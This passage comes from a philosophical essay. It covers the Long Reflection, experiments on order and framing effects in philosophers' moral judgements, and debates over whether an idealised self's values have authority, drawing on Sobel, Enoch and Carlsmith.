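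Moorhouse and MacAskill's last objection matters most for replacement. Much past progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued their own case. Chickens and people who do not exist yet cannot do this. In the replacement case, only the people who would die can object, because the happier people who would replace them do not exist yet. The pressure that helped to end slavery would therefore favour existing people, whether or not they are in the right.

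These objections weaken the claim that later moral views tend to be better than earlier ones, but they do less harm to Williams's argument. Past and present societies contradict each other about slavery, the position of women and the treatment of prisoners. If present values are correct, most earlier societies were badly wrong, and if they are not, the present one is badly wrong. Either way, confident and widely shared moral views have a poor record. So history gives the agent more reason to doubt her own views than to trust the reflection's.

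Some people who accept much of this still put their hopes in the historical process. Wei Dai, in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks human beings are too flawed to be trusted with very powerful technologies, and that more time to think would not by itself fix these flaws. His main hope is that the progress people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on them over a very long time may continue if nobody gains the power to stop it. Toby Ord replied that he saw the Long Reflection in almost exactly this way, as a continuation of the messy improvement that philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have already brought about. He was wary of formalising the process because that might make it more likely to get stuck. But if nobody knows what caused the progress, it is uncertain whether a Long Reflection would preserve the cause.

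### Experiments on moral judgement

Much of the experimental work uses trolley problems. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the man. The doctrine of double effect is a well-known attempt to justify the difference. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect of achieving it.

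Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of such cases in different orders. People who have just considered Push tend to judge Switch more harshly, and the philosophers shifted about as much as the comparison groups. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that the order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of another pair of cases favoured the same answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among people with a doctorate who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophers often form a judgement under influences they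 do not notice, and then choose a principle that fits it.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether people make better moral judgments when they have to stop and think. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Those participants took about twice as long, with the median time on the first trolley case rising from 49 seconds to 98.

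The order of the scenarios still affected participants' judgements. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), they rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The share who rated Push and Switch equally bad was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Ratings of Push differed by only 0.18 standard deviations between the two orders.

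Wording had a larger effect. In one problem, a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Another version describes the same options by how many people will die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the first question they saw was worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

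Neither effect was detectably smaller among participants told to reflect, or among philosophers who knew the problems, claimed expertise in them, or said they already had a stable opinion. Reflection did change participants' answers, even though it did not detectably reduce the influence of order. Of those who reflected, 39% rated the two trolley cases as equally bad, against 54% of the rest.

The study did not replicate the earlier effect of case order on philosophers' endorsement of double effect. This time 59% endorsed the principle after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, although only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few to settle the matter. The cases did affect answers about a different principle. Of the philosophers who had read about dropping a man through a trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally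 better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing him.

Some participants may also have had a sensible reason to respond to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second question as on the first, and it did not. Some people may also have thought the certain and the risky option equally good and let the wording break the tie, which would be harmless. The trolley results are harder to explain this way, since either the two acts are equally bad or they are not.

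*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) reports that other researchers have confirmed the findings about order effects in philosophers. Yet in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. Training may help in ways these experiments did not test. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier work in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, and in which philosophy graduate students were better than other people at evaluating arguments. Training could improve how people reason from their moral judgements without making those judgements more stable. In an inquiry, such people would catch many bad inferences, but their premises might still depend on the order in which they had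 met the examples.

Other researchers have asked whether reflection pushes people towards a particular moral view. This matters for the replacement case because an agent who thought reflection makes people more utilitarian could use that to predict the verdict. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had people do the same kind of tricky maths problems before considering moral dilemmas, to put them in a reflective frame of mind. These people gave more utilitarian answers. In a second experiment, people read about consensual sex between adult siblings and either a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had extra time to think.

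The second result is more encouraging for a Long Reflection, because it suggests that time helps people tell good arguments from bad. However, an effect that appears only when two conditions combine can easily arise by chance, so it needs a lot of confirmation. The first result has not held up well in replications. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study and records both as failures. In one, people who had seen the maths problems first did not give stronger utilitarian responses.

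*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a more recent study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. So the agent should not assume that longer thought leads to utilitarian conclusions. Even if it did, she would have to ask whether people had seen that utilitarianism was right or had only learned to ignore a justified reluctance to harm.

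### From minutes to centuries

Spending 98 seconds alone with a trolley problem is very unlike taking part in a Long Reflection. Nobody argues with the participant, she cannot sleep on her answer, and she never learns that people who saw the cases in the other order answered differently. In a Long Reflection lasting a few centuries, people would meet the same examples in every order and compare notes. If what they read first had pushed some people one way and others the opposite way, the errors might roughly cancel.

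But a bias that everyone shares does not cancel out, and a whole field can learn its examples in the same order. The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised this possibility in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley in a variant where the side-track loops back towards the five, so that the one person's body is what saves them. They first met this variant alongside the ordinary Switch case. Otsuka wondered whether they would have thought it impermissible if they had first met a looping case alongside Push instead. When he taught the examples to students in roughly that order, most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one was wrong. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on trolley problems and found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the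 conclusions they reach. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not test Otsuka's idea, since all those authors had learned the cases from the same literature.

Discovering a bias is also easier than correcting it. Suppose the participants learn that people condemn flipping the switch more often after reading Push. They now know that something irrelevant affects some of their judgements, but they don't know whether reading Push first reveals what is wrong with flipping the switch or makes a permissible act look wrong. Another commenter suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this could reduce the effect or strengthen it, and added that even if their answers became stable, they might be wrong.

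Experiments like these measure inconsistency, so they can establish a minimum rate of error but not a maximum. If the share of people who rate Push and Switch as equally bad rises from 24% to 45% when the order changes, at least 21 people in every 100 would have answered differently in the other order. Whatever the right answer is, each of those people would get it wrong in one of the two orders. The true error rate could be higher, because people who would give the same answer in both orders may also be wrong.

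The experiments therefore count against one easy defence of the Long Reflection, that clever, well-trained people who think carefully about a moral question will be free of ordinary biases. They provide very little evidence about how much criticism and the passing of generations would reduce those biases. This research doesn't provide a better figure than the made-up 10%, and an agent looking for one should be wary of any precise estimate.

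### How a reflection can go wrong

More time for moral reflection also brings dangers. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines the best setting he can think of for such reflection, a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser. A person there can test her views by simulating other lives, including versions of her own in which she read the same books in a different order. Gloor then lists ways reflection could go wrong even in this setting.

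Some of the trouble comes from the setting. Years of reflection alone could make a person lonely and bored, and she might have a breakdown or rush to settle her values just to be finished. She could invite friends, but then she might want to impress them, or come to share their values because she is fond of them. Life in the retreat also lacks the emergencies that shape many people's moral commitments. Someone who devotes herself to fighting poverty may do so partly because people are suffering now, and Gloor thinks she would be less likely to take up such a cause while the outside world is on pause. It is hard to say whether that would make her judgement clearer or take away something it needs.

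A Long Reflection would involve billions of people living ordinary lives, so social pressure is a greater worry than isolation. Over long enough periods, such pressure can change what people believe as well as what they say. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone who looked only at their present opinions could mistake this disapproval for the result of moral inquiry. If one government or church could punish dissent during a Long Reflection, people might come to complete agreement in the same way, which is one reason unanimity alone would be weak evidence.

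Pleasure could distort a reflection even without outside pressure. In Gloor's example, someone asks for a simulation to help her compare different kinds of pleasure, a reasonable subject for a moral inquirer. Centuries later, she is still in the simulation and has forgotten most of her ideals.

Arguments can have a similar effect. Gloor imagines a book like Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, but one that most readers find highly persuasive, and a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to keep eating it. To them, this might feel like being convinced by a morality of sweets. A search for arguments that persuade as many people as possible is likely to find ones that exploit some feature of the human mind, whether or not they are good arguments. Dai thinks plausible-sounding philosophy easily leads people astray, and gives Rand's Objectivism and the Marxist doctrine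 of dialectical materialism as examples. Hero worship and flattery can also lead people astray.

Some people would have strong reasons to interfere with a Long Reflection, because it would decide what happens to an enormous amount of resources. Gloor mentions attackers who simulate other people's reflections to learn how to influence the outcome. More familiar methods would also work, such as paying for one side's research or controlling which questions come up first. Even a well-meaning AI adviser might steer people through its choice of words if it was wrong about what they valued.

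Malevolent participants, who want power or enjoy cruelty, have something to hide, and others may catch them lying. Fanatics can be harder to deal with. Williams's crusaders and inquisitors mostly believed what they said, so a rule that admitted only sincere participants would have let them in. A fanatic who will never change his mind also has an advantage in a very long discussion if everyone else is open to persuasion, because others can move towards his view while he stays put. Excluding everyone who holds a view firmly would not be a good solution either, because it would exclude the agent, who firmly opposes killing people to make room for happier ones.

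Dai and Ord disagree about when people would have to deal with these problems. Ord wants humanity to reach safety from extinction and similar disasters first, and then to correct its flaws as part of the reflection. Dai thinks that such safety is possible only once people have corrected most of their flaws, since an early mistake could send the whole process permanently off course. On either view, flawed people would have to judge whether they had become less flawed, using the abilities they were trying to repair.

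### Telling insight from distortion

Two examples from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith show how hard it can be to tell whether a change in someone's values is an improvement or a corruption. In one, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves, and would do the same to her. The novel contains no false statements or logical mistakes. In the other, people who spend time in an experience machine, which produces intense bliss, come to regard time in the machine as the highest good. The machine does this through reward signals in the brain that are stronger than those from travel, good food or falling in love, but of the same kind.

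The novel might brainwash people, or it might show them something true that altruists prefer not to see. The machine might be addictive, or it might be the only way to find out how good an experience can be. If we still assume that there are moral facts, each case has a right answer, and the agent needs a way to find it without first knowing whether egoism is true or bliss is the highest good.

One test of a process that changes people's moral views is whether it would have worked for any message. If a fiery speaker could have talked you into anything, the fact that he talked you into egoism is no evidence for egoism, because he would have succeeded just as often if it were false. The test helps detect crude manipulation, but a novel that converts readers to egoism would pass it if no author could write an equally persuasive one for altruism. The novel could still get past readers' judgement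 because of what it says.

For the machine, the answer depends on how one describes the process. This machine can only make people value bliss, but strong rewards in general can make people value almost anything that comes with them, including gambling. Under that broader description, the machine resembles the speaker who could sell anything. The test also flags processes that few people would call distortion. A child comes to love whatever town and family she grows up in, so this process hardly depends on content either. Her love is poor evidence that her town is better than others, but that doesn't make loving it a mistake.

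Another idea is to trust only changes that the agent would have approved of beforehand. The altruist would refuse to read the novel if she knew its effect, so her conversion would fail this test. But a slave-owner could also refuse to live among enslaved people for a year if he knew that it would make him an abolitionist. When people can veto a process because they dislike where it leads, they can protect their worst views along with their best ones.

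She could instead decide whether she approves of the process without being told where it leads. She may well approve of reading widely, including serious novels by people she disagrees with, such as this one. Approval in advance can also lead to disaster in small steps. Someone who enters the machine for an hour, for good reasons, may come out wanting a day, and after that a year. They approve of each visit before it begins, but at the start they would not have approved of spending their life there.

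A commenter on Dai's post proposed a version of this test for all of humanity. If nearly everyone eventually holds values that people in 2026 would hate, then some all-consuming ideology has probably taken over. The commenter acknowledged that if earlier civilisations had adopted this rule, they would probably have made the obedience of wives permanent.

Approving of a change in one's values afterwards is weak evidence of having learned anything from it. The new egoist is glad to have read the novel, and people who use the machine are grateful for it, but people are usually pleased with their new values whether or not they have learned anything. A competent brainwasher would make sure that his victims approved of what he had done. Disapproval is more informative. If former readers recovered their altruism within a year and were embarrassed about the episode, that would count against the novel,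 though not decisively, because people also lose sight of things they once understood.

The most promising test is to repeat the reflection from other starting points. One person could do this with Gloor's simulations, and a Long Reflection could do it by having separate communities study the same question without contact. If altruists turn into egoists only when they read the novel young, or before they have read any replies to it, its effect looks accidental. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects in their experiments by making this kind of comparison.

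However, Carlsmith's novel affects people consistently, and so does the machine. If a thousand people read the novel separately, all of them might become egoists. That could happen because egoism is true and the novel makes this clear, or because the novel exploits a weakness that all humans share, just as an addictive drug has much the same effect in every country. A result that fails to repeat is ambiguous too, since some people may lack the experience they need to see a truth, and sound reflections might reach different conclusions.

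The tests are more useful for ruling out particular explanations of a verdict than for showing that a whole reflection is reliable. Suppose the participants endorse replacement after many generations in which most people spent part of their lives in experience machines. They now think bliss matters more than anything else, and they see newcomers designed for bliss as a great improvement on existing people. The agent cannot tell from the verdict alone whether using the machines helped them discover a truth or distorted their judgment. If communities that had never used the machines independently reached the same verdict, she could stop worrying about the machines. She could then look for other influences the communities shared, such as a founding text or an admired teacher, and compare them with communities that lacked those influences, for as long as she could find groups that differed. Comparing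 human communities will not expose a bias that all humans share, but the agent probably has any such bias too, and it may underlie her own view of replacement.

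## If there is no independent moral truth, why should an idealised self's values have authority?

The estimates of reliability so far depend on there being moral facts, independent of anyone's attitudes, that a reflection can get right or wrong. Without such facts, the agent can't treat the verdict as evidence of them, and she needs another reason to care what she would think after a very long inquiry. Idealising subjectivism supplies one. On this view, whether replacement is wrong for her depends on whether she would condemn it after idealised reflection, so her idealised self's opinion settles the question. It is less clear why a hypothetical self should have so much authority over her.

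### What idealisation is for

People often think they were wrong about what they valued, or wonder whether they are wrong now. Someone who rejects independent moral truths could hold that whatever a person values is valuable for that person, but then no one could ever be wrong about what is valuable for them.

Carlsmith (2021) describes several people whose values seem open to correction. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot without feelings. Betty is passionate about a cause but doesn't realise that she only wants to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, and he would give it away if he pictured those lives more vividly. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Each of them would have different attitudes if they knew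 more, imagined things better or were more as they want to be. An idealising subjectivist says that their mistake consists in this difference between their actual and idealised attitudes.

On this view, only a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable. If someone's idealised self wanted as much suffering as possible, that person would not be making a mistake by causing it. Carlsmith thinks subjectivists have to accept at least some cases like this. He is more troubled by the question of what counts as idealising someone.

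### From ideal observers to ideal advisors

The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth century. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Henry Sidgwick defined the desirable as what a person would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

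Roderick Firth applied the idea to right and wrong in his 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". He argued that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all vividly at once, is consistent, and has no personal interests or passions that favour one individual over another. Otherwise he is a normal human being, not an improved version of the agent. He could not condemn replacement on the grounds that it would kill his own children, though he might condemn it on behalf of everyone it would kill.

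Richard Brandt idealised the agent herself, and held that what matters is what she would want if she were better informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind. A dislike of all dogs that came from one bad bite might not survive. Brandt took the available information to be roughly the science of the person's day, logic, and whatever public evidence supports, so his ideal self is far from omniscient.

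But a well-informed person's wants can be a poor guide for someone who knows less. The pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self would not want to look it up, because she would already know. So several philosophers ask what the ideal self would advise the actual self to do.

Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) proposes that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. In another 1986 paper, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, regardless of what the fully informed Lonnie would like to drink himself.

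David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), was more selective about which attitude counts and how it should be idealised. He thought that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict may desire his drug without valuing it. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. This requires an accurate sense of what the thing would be like, but not knowledge of every fact. The account relies on what people with this acquaintance would themselves value, not on what they would advise people with less imagination.

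Michael Smith returned to the idea of advice in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that an agent has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. That self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making its desires more coherent and unified. Smith also thought that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, which would mean that everyone in those circumstances has the same reasons.

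Not all these philosophers considered themselves anti-realists; Railton, for example, defends what he calls moral realism. But each explains value or reasons by what someone would want or approve of, so none counts as a realist under the definition used here, which requires truths independent of what anyone would think.

The difference between an idealised self's desires and its advice matters for replacement. An idealised self that had outgrown its attachments might not mind being replaced. On Brandt's account, this indifference would be directly relevant, because the idealised self's own desires count. On Railton's account, the idealised self would still have to consider what it wants for the actual agent, who is attached to her own life and to other people's.

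### Can one self compare every life?

An ideal self that must be fully acquainted with its options faces a difficulty when those options are whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable. Two of his four main objections assume that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. In one of his examples, someone who has had many kisses cannot find out what any of the later ones would have been like as her first.

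The ideal self could get round this by living one possible life, forgetting it, living the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it. Someone who suddenly recalls a year of religious devotion, along with thousands of other lives, may no longer be able to see what the devotion was like from the inside. Sobel also suggests that the process could drive the ideal self mad. One could require the ideal self to be sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the actual agent could stay sane through this.

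Another problem is that people change over time. Even if an agent's ideal self at one moment could judge every life, her ideal self at a later moment might judge differently, and choosing one moment seems arbitrary. Adding up their opinions requires a common scale. Suppose one ideal self rates refusing replacement at 10 and accepting it at 4, while a later one rates them at 1 and 5. Refusing wins 11 to 9. If the later self's ratings should count double, accepting wins 14 to 12, but the two selves' preferences don't determine whether they should.

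Sobel's remaining objection is that the ideal self, used to far better experiences, might see ordinary human life as we would see life after severe brain damage. It might then advise the actual agent that she would be better off dead, even if her life is good by any ordinary standard. The same problem arises for replacement. If an idealised self that had lived the newcomers' lives said that the agent should make way for them, this might be because it understood how much better those lives are, or because it had got used to a life worth 80 units and could no longer appreciate one worth 50.

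Connie Rosati's 1995 article "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" makes a related argument about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing it, gives the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of deliberate obtuseness. She can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person, but to appreciate each of these lives she must already have a certain sort of personality. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

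Rosati also doubts that such an advisor would have authority even if it could exist. A tactless person's ideal advisor needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself loves it.

There are replies to both arguments. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that an ideal advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments target full information, so a theory could instead require the agent to know as much as she is capable of knowing. That would give up some of the more ambitious comparisons between lives. But an account of value need not rank every pair of possible lives, and someone asking whether replacement is wrong may not need to know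 which of two careers she never had would have suited her better.

Rosati claims that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that Rosati draws the boundary of the self in the wrong place, because a person's ideals are part of her motivations. A tactless person might lack empathy and still wish she had more, in which case her more empathetic ideal self would not be a stranger to her. This reply helps less if she has no such wish, or if her ideal self has gone far beyond anything she hoped to become.

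To work out what a person wants, Crazy88 and the co-author suggest that a machine could simulate several ideal versions of her, developing from different ages and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No member has to live every life, so the problems about amnesia disappear. Crazy88 and the co-author admit that no member could compare all the lives either, and that a badly chosen parliament could be made up of mad members. They say the first problem might rule out the proposal as a definition of value. Whether it also makes the proposal unworkable as a method for finding out what someone values depends on whether the members together know enough to produce a good outcome.

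That distinction helps only if there is something for the method to approximate, just as a rough thermometer is useful because there is a temperature to measure. If what is valuable for the agent consists in what her ideal self would favour, and nobody can say which self that is, it is unclear what the parliament's vote approximates.

### Does idealising assume a truth to be found?

David Enoch raises a more basic objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He asks why a subjectivist should prefer an ideal self's desires to the actual agent's, even if every ideal self were coherent and sane.

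On one argument, improving a judge makes sense if the judge is tracking something. Someone who uses her watch to find out the time has good reason to replace a weak battery, because the watch will then be more likely to show the right time. But suppose that the reading on the watch *made* it that time. Then a watch with a weak battery couldn't be wrong, and there would be no point in replacing the battery. Idealising subjectivists think their ideal self's attitudes create value rather than track an independent value, so they seem to have lost the usual reason for improving the judge.

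Defenders of idealisation could simply say that idealised desires give better answers than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks a theory needs some rationale beyond fitting the cases, since many other theories could be made to fit them too. Defenders could also point out that people who are unsure about something often try to imagine it more fully, and trust their judgement more afterwards. Enoch replies that people probably do this because they think they are discovering values that are already there.

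He concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. Their theory naturally favours a person's actual desires, since part of its appeal is that someone's good should not be alien to her, but actual desires give hopeless answers. Idealised desires give better answers, but the subjectivist can't explain why they should count. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that ordinary moral thought assumes independent values, say that it is mistaken, and offer idealisation as part of a replacement for it. Many of the philosophers he criticises had presented their theories this way.

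Sobel replied in 2009 that Enoch had missed the best reason for idealising, which is that accurate information gives people desires that respond to what their options would really be like. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart because she falsely imagines that they are compatible wants, in a sense, the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. The ideal self therefore does track facts about each option, but these are ordinary facts with no value built into them.

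Sobel gives the example of a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The experimenters clean her palate between tastes, change the order of the flavours, and make sure that she hasn't just brushed her teeth. These precautions let her taste the ice cream properly before she chooses. They don't assume that there is a correct favourite for her to detect, or require anyone to know which flavour should win. Sobel adds that full information would be a strange choice for philosophers trying to get the answers they already wanted, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

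He also disputes that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default. A person who has never tried butter pecan ice cream has no desire for it, but if she would love it, it is hardly alien to her. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good without worrying that they will end up with desires that are not their own.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems to succeed for cases like the marriage, but it justifies less than most idealisers want. It supports giving the agent an accurate picture of her options, but not obviously making her more patient, empathetic or consistent, except where this helps her see what the options are like. Sobel restricts his defence to well-being and allows that subjectivism is more contentious outside matters of taste.

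Replacement shows the limit of correcting values with better information. Suppose the agent knows exactly what it would be like to be one of the newcomers, and what it would be like for the present population to die painlessly. If she had falsely imagined the newcomers' lives as dull, this knowledge might change her mind, and Sobel has explained why the change would be a correction. But in the hard version of the case she has made no such mistake. She still has to decide how to weigh the claims of the living against the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist, and she could forecast each outcome perfectly without knowing the answer.

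### Can full information fix the procedure?

Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose only aim is to make paperclips, with that aim written in a particular place in its program. Anyone could make Clippy more intelligent and better informed and check that the aim had stayed the same. But idealising Clippy would be unnecessary, since one could just read the aim in its program.

Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no separate place in the mind where their values are stored. A person's beliefs, desires, habits and principles are tangled together and often conflict, and idealising is meant to turn them into a coherent set of values. Her values, in the sense that matters, are whatever the right procedure produces, so she can't choose that procedure by checking that it leaves her values unchanged. Nor can she check the result against an independent truth. Yet some procedures are plainly wrong,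 such as altering her brain until she values eating bricks above everything else.

One way to rule these out would be to find a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate. Carlsmith finds it tempting because an agent who knows everything has nothing left to learn about the world. If there are no independent values, there is no further fact she could regret having missed.

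Carlsmith's doubts begin with what an idealised self would be like. No human brain could hold all the relevant information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines, which are computing something the actual Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

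Joe could create the world that galaxy Joe favours or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He understands the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he would also agree with the brick-eaters if he went through the process that produces them. He wants to know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that he can't see, or has turned into something like Clippy that happens to have started out as him. For a realist, this would be a question about whether galaxy Joe had discovered the truth, but an idealising subjectivist first has to say whether becoming galaxy Joe counts as idealisation.

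Carlsmith adds that one could also ask what a dog or an ant would value with full information. Idealising a dog could presumably produce a godlike intelligence, but few people would consult that intelligence about whether to have the dog put down. If the result has little authority over the dog, what makes human beings different? Perhaps the difference is that people care about being well informed and dogs, as far as anyone knows, do not. But this answer relies on people's attitudes, which the procedure was supposed to do without.

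Full information also leaves a great deal undecided. Idealising subjectivists usually follow David Hume in thinking that facts alone can't tell anyone what to want for its own sake. If so, more facts will not tell her either. Galaxy Joe would still have to decide what to do when two of his basic desires conflicted, or when a principle he accepted contradicted his judgement about a case. (He might also end up with different values if he learned the same things in a different order.)

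The procedure therefore has to include rules for settling these conflicts. One method is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. It has no rule for how much a simple principle should count against a strong judgement. The total view is simple, and the agent's judgement about replacement is strong, so the answer may depend almost entirely on that weighting. The weighting that works best in science, where we can check results against the world, may not suit ethics if anti-realism is true. If simplicity is useful in science, it is because true theories are often simple. An anti-realist has no reason to expect the same in ethics, since she thinks there are no independent moral truths.

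Other additions raise the same problem. Many theories give the ideal self a vivid imagination and a calm temper. If there were an independent moral truth, these qualities could be justified by showing that they helped the ideal self detect it more reliably. Without such a truth, preferring calm reflection to angry reflection looks like a value judgement. That judgement needs a source, and the natural place to look for one is the agent.

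### Can the agent's own attitudes fix it?

Suppose the right way to idealise an agent is the one she now favours. If she wants to be idealised into someone calm, empathetic and well read, then her ideal self has those traits. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, and it explains why forced changes to her brain do not count as idealisation.

One difficulty is that she may not favour any single procedure. She may want to reflect alone, to avoid pressure, and also to argue with other people, so they can correct her. If she needs to idealise herself to choose between these, she first has to know which procedure to use. Carlsmith compares this to asking a group that disagrees about voting systems to choose one by voting under the best system.

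Even if the agent had a clear preference, it is not obvious why her attitudes about reflection should outrank her other attitudes. Harriet, for example, wants her colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Most people would say her ideal self lacks the cruel desire, but the fact that one desire is about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority. Smith raised a similar objection to theories that give special authority to desires about one's desires. An agent who values consistency likewise has a reason to resolve conflicts among her views, but perhaps consistency should count as one value among others. Her conviction that replacement is wrong could then outweigh it, and she might keep that conviction even if she could not fit it into a consistent theory.

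Her favourite procedure would also be beyond criticism, since she would use it to assess all her other attitudes and could use none of them to assess it. People don't usually think about reflection this way. If the agent learned that her preferred way of reflecting would lead her to accept replacement, she might conclude that she had been wrong about replacement, but she might equally conclude that something was wrong with the way of reflecting. Someone else might have a preference that seems even worse, such as for a procedure that fixed his beliefs early and kept him from ever learning that they were false. One might reply that he would not want this if he were more idealised.

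### Why self-endorsement is too easy

That thought suggests the remaining option, which is to use the procedure the agent would choose if she were idealised. As it stands, this is circular. We can't find out what her idealised self would choose until we know how to idealise her, and her idealised self's choice was supposed to tell us how.

A defender might use the circle as a test, and say that the right procedure is one the agent would approve of after going through it. A great many procedures would pass. Suppose that a procedure leads the agent to values that favour replacement. She now wants people to accept replacement, and she can see that the procedure makes them accept it, so by her new standards she has a good reason to approve of it. Someone who had become a firm opponent of replacement through a different procedure could approve of that procedure for the same kind of reason.

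Brainwashing could also meet the requirement, since a competent brainwasher secures his victim's approval. Her approval shows that her new attitudes agree with each other, but not that they are connected to what she cared about before, and that connection made her ideal self relevant to her. The requirement would still rule out procedures that people regret, but it would leave so many others that the agent could not learn from it whether replacement is wrong for her.

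One could combine actual and idealised attitudes, for example by letting the agent choose a procedure now and having improved versions of her check each step. Carlsmith imagines being told that what is valuable for him is what ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years' thought, if ten more copies would approve every step after another thousand years' thought. He wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further group to check the checkers. Any real procedure has to stop somewhere, which is fine if the aim is just to get better advice than one has now. But this procedure is supposed to define what is valuable, so if a longer version would have exposed a mistake in it, it defined the wrong thing. Carlsmith can see no point at which that worry would go away.

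### Advisors whose authority one grants

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best thought of as advisors. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how far to defer to what a hypothetical self would think. But no such self has authority over them just because they would become it under certain conditions.

Carlsmith puts this in terms of a distinction between passive and active ethics, which he adapts from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone with a passive view treats every choice as an attempt to match a standard that already exists. Realists look for that standard in the moral facts, and idealisers look for it in their ideal selves. He thinks this eventually fails for idealisers. Suppose someone believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. She should now do whatever she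 would do in her present situation, but what she would do in that situation is try to do what she should. She still has no answer, because she is waiting for herself to decide.

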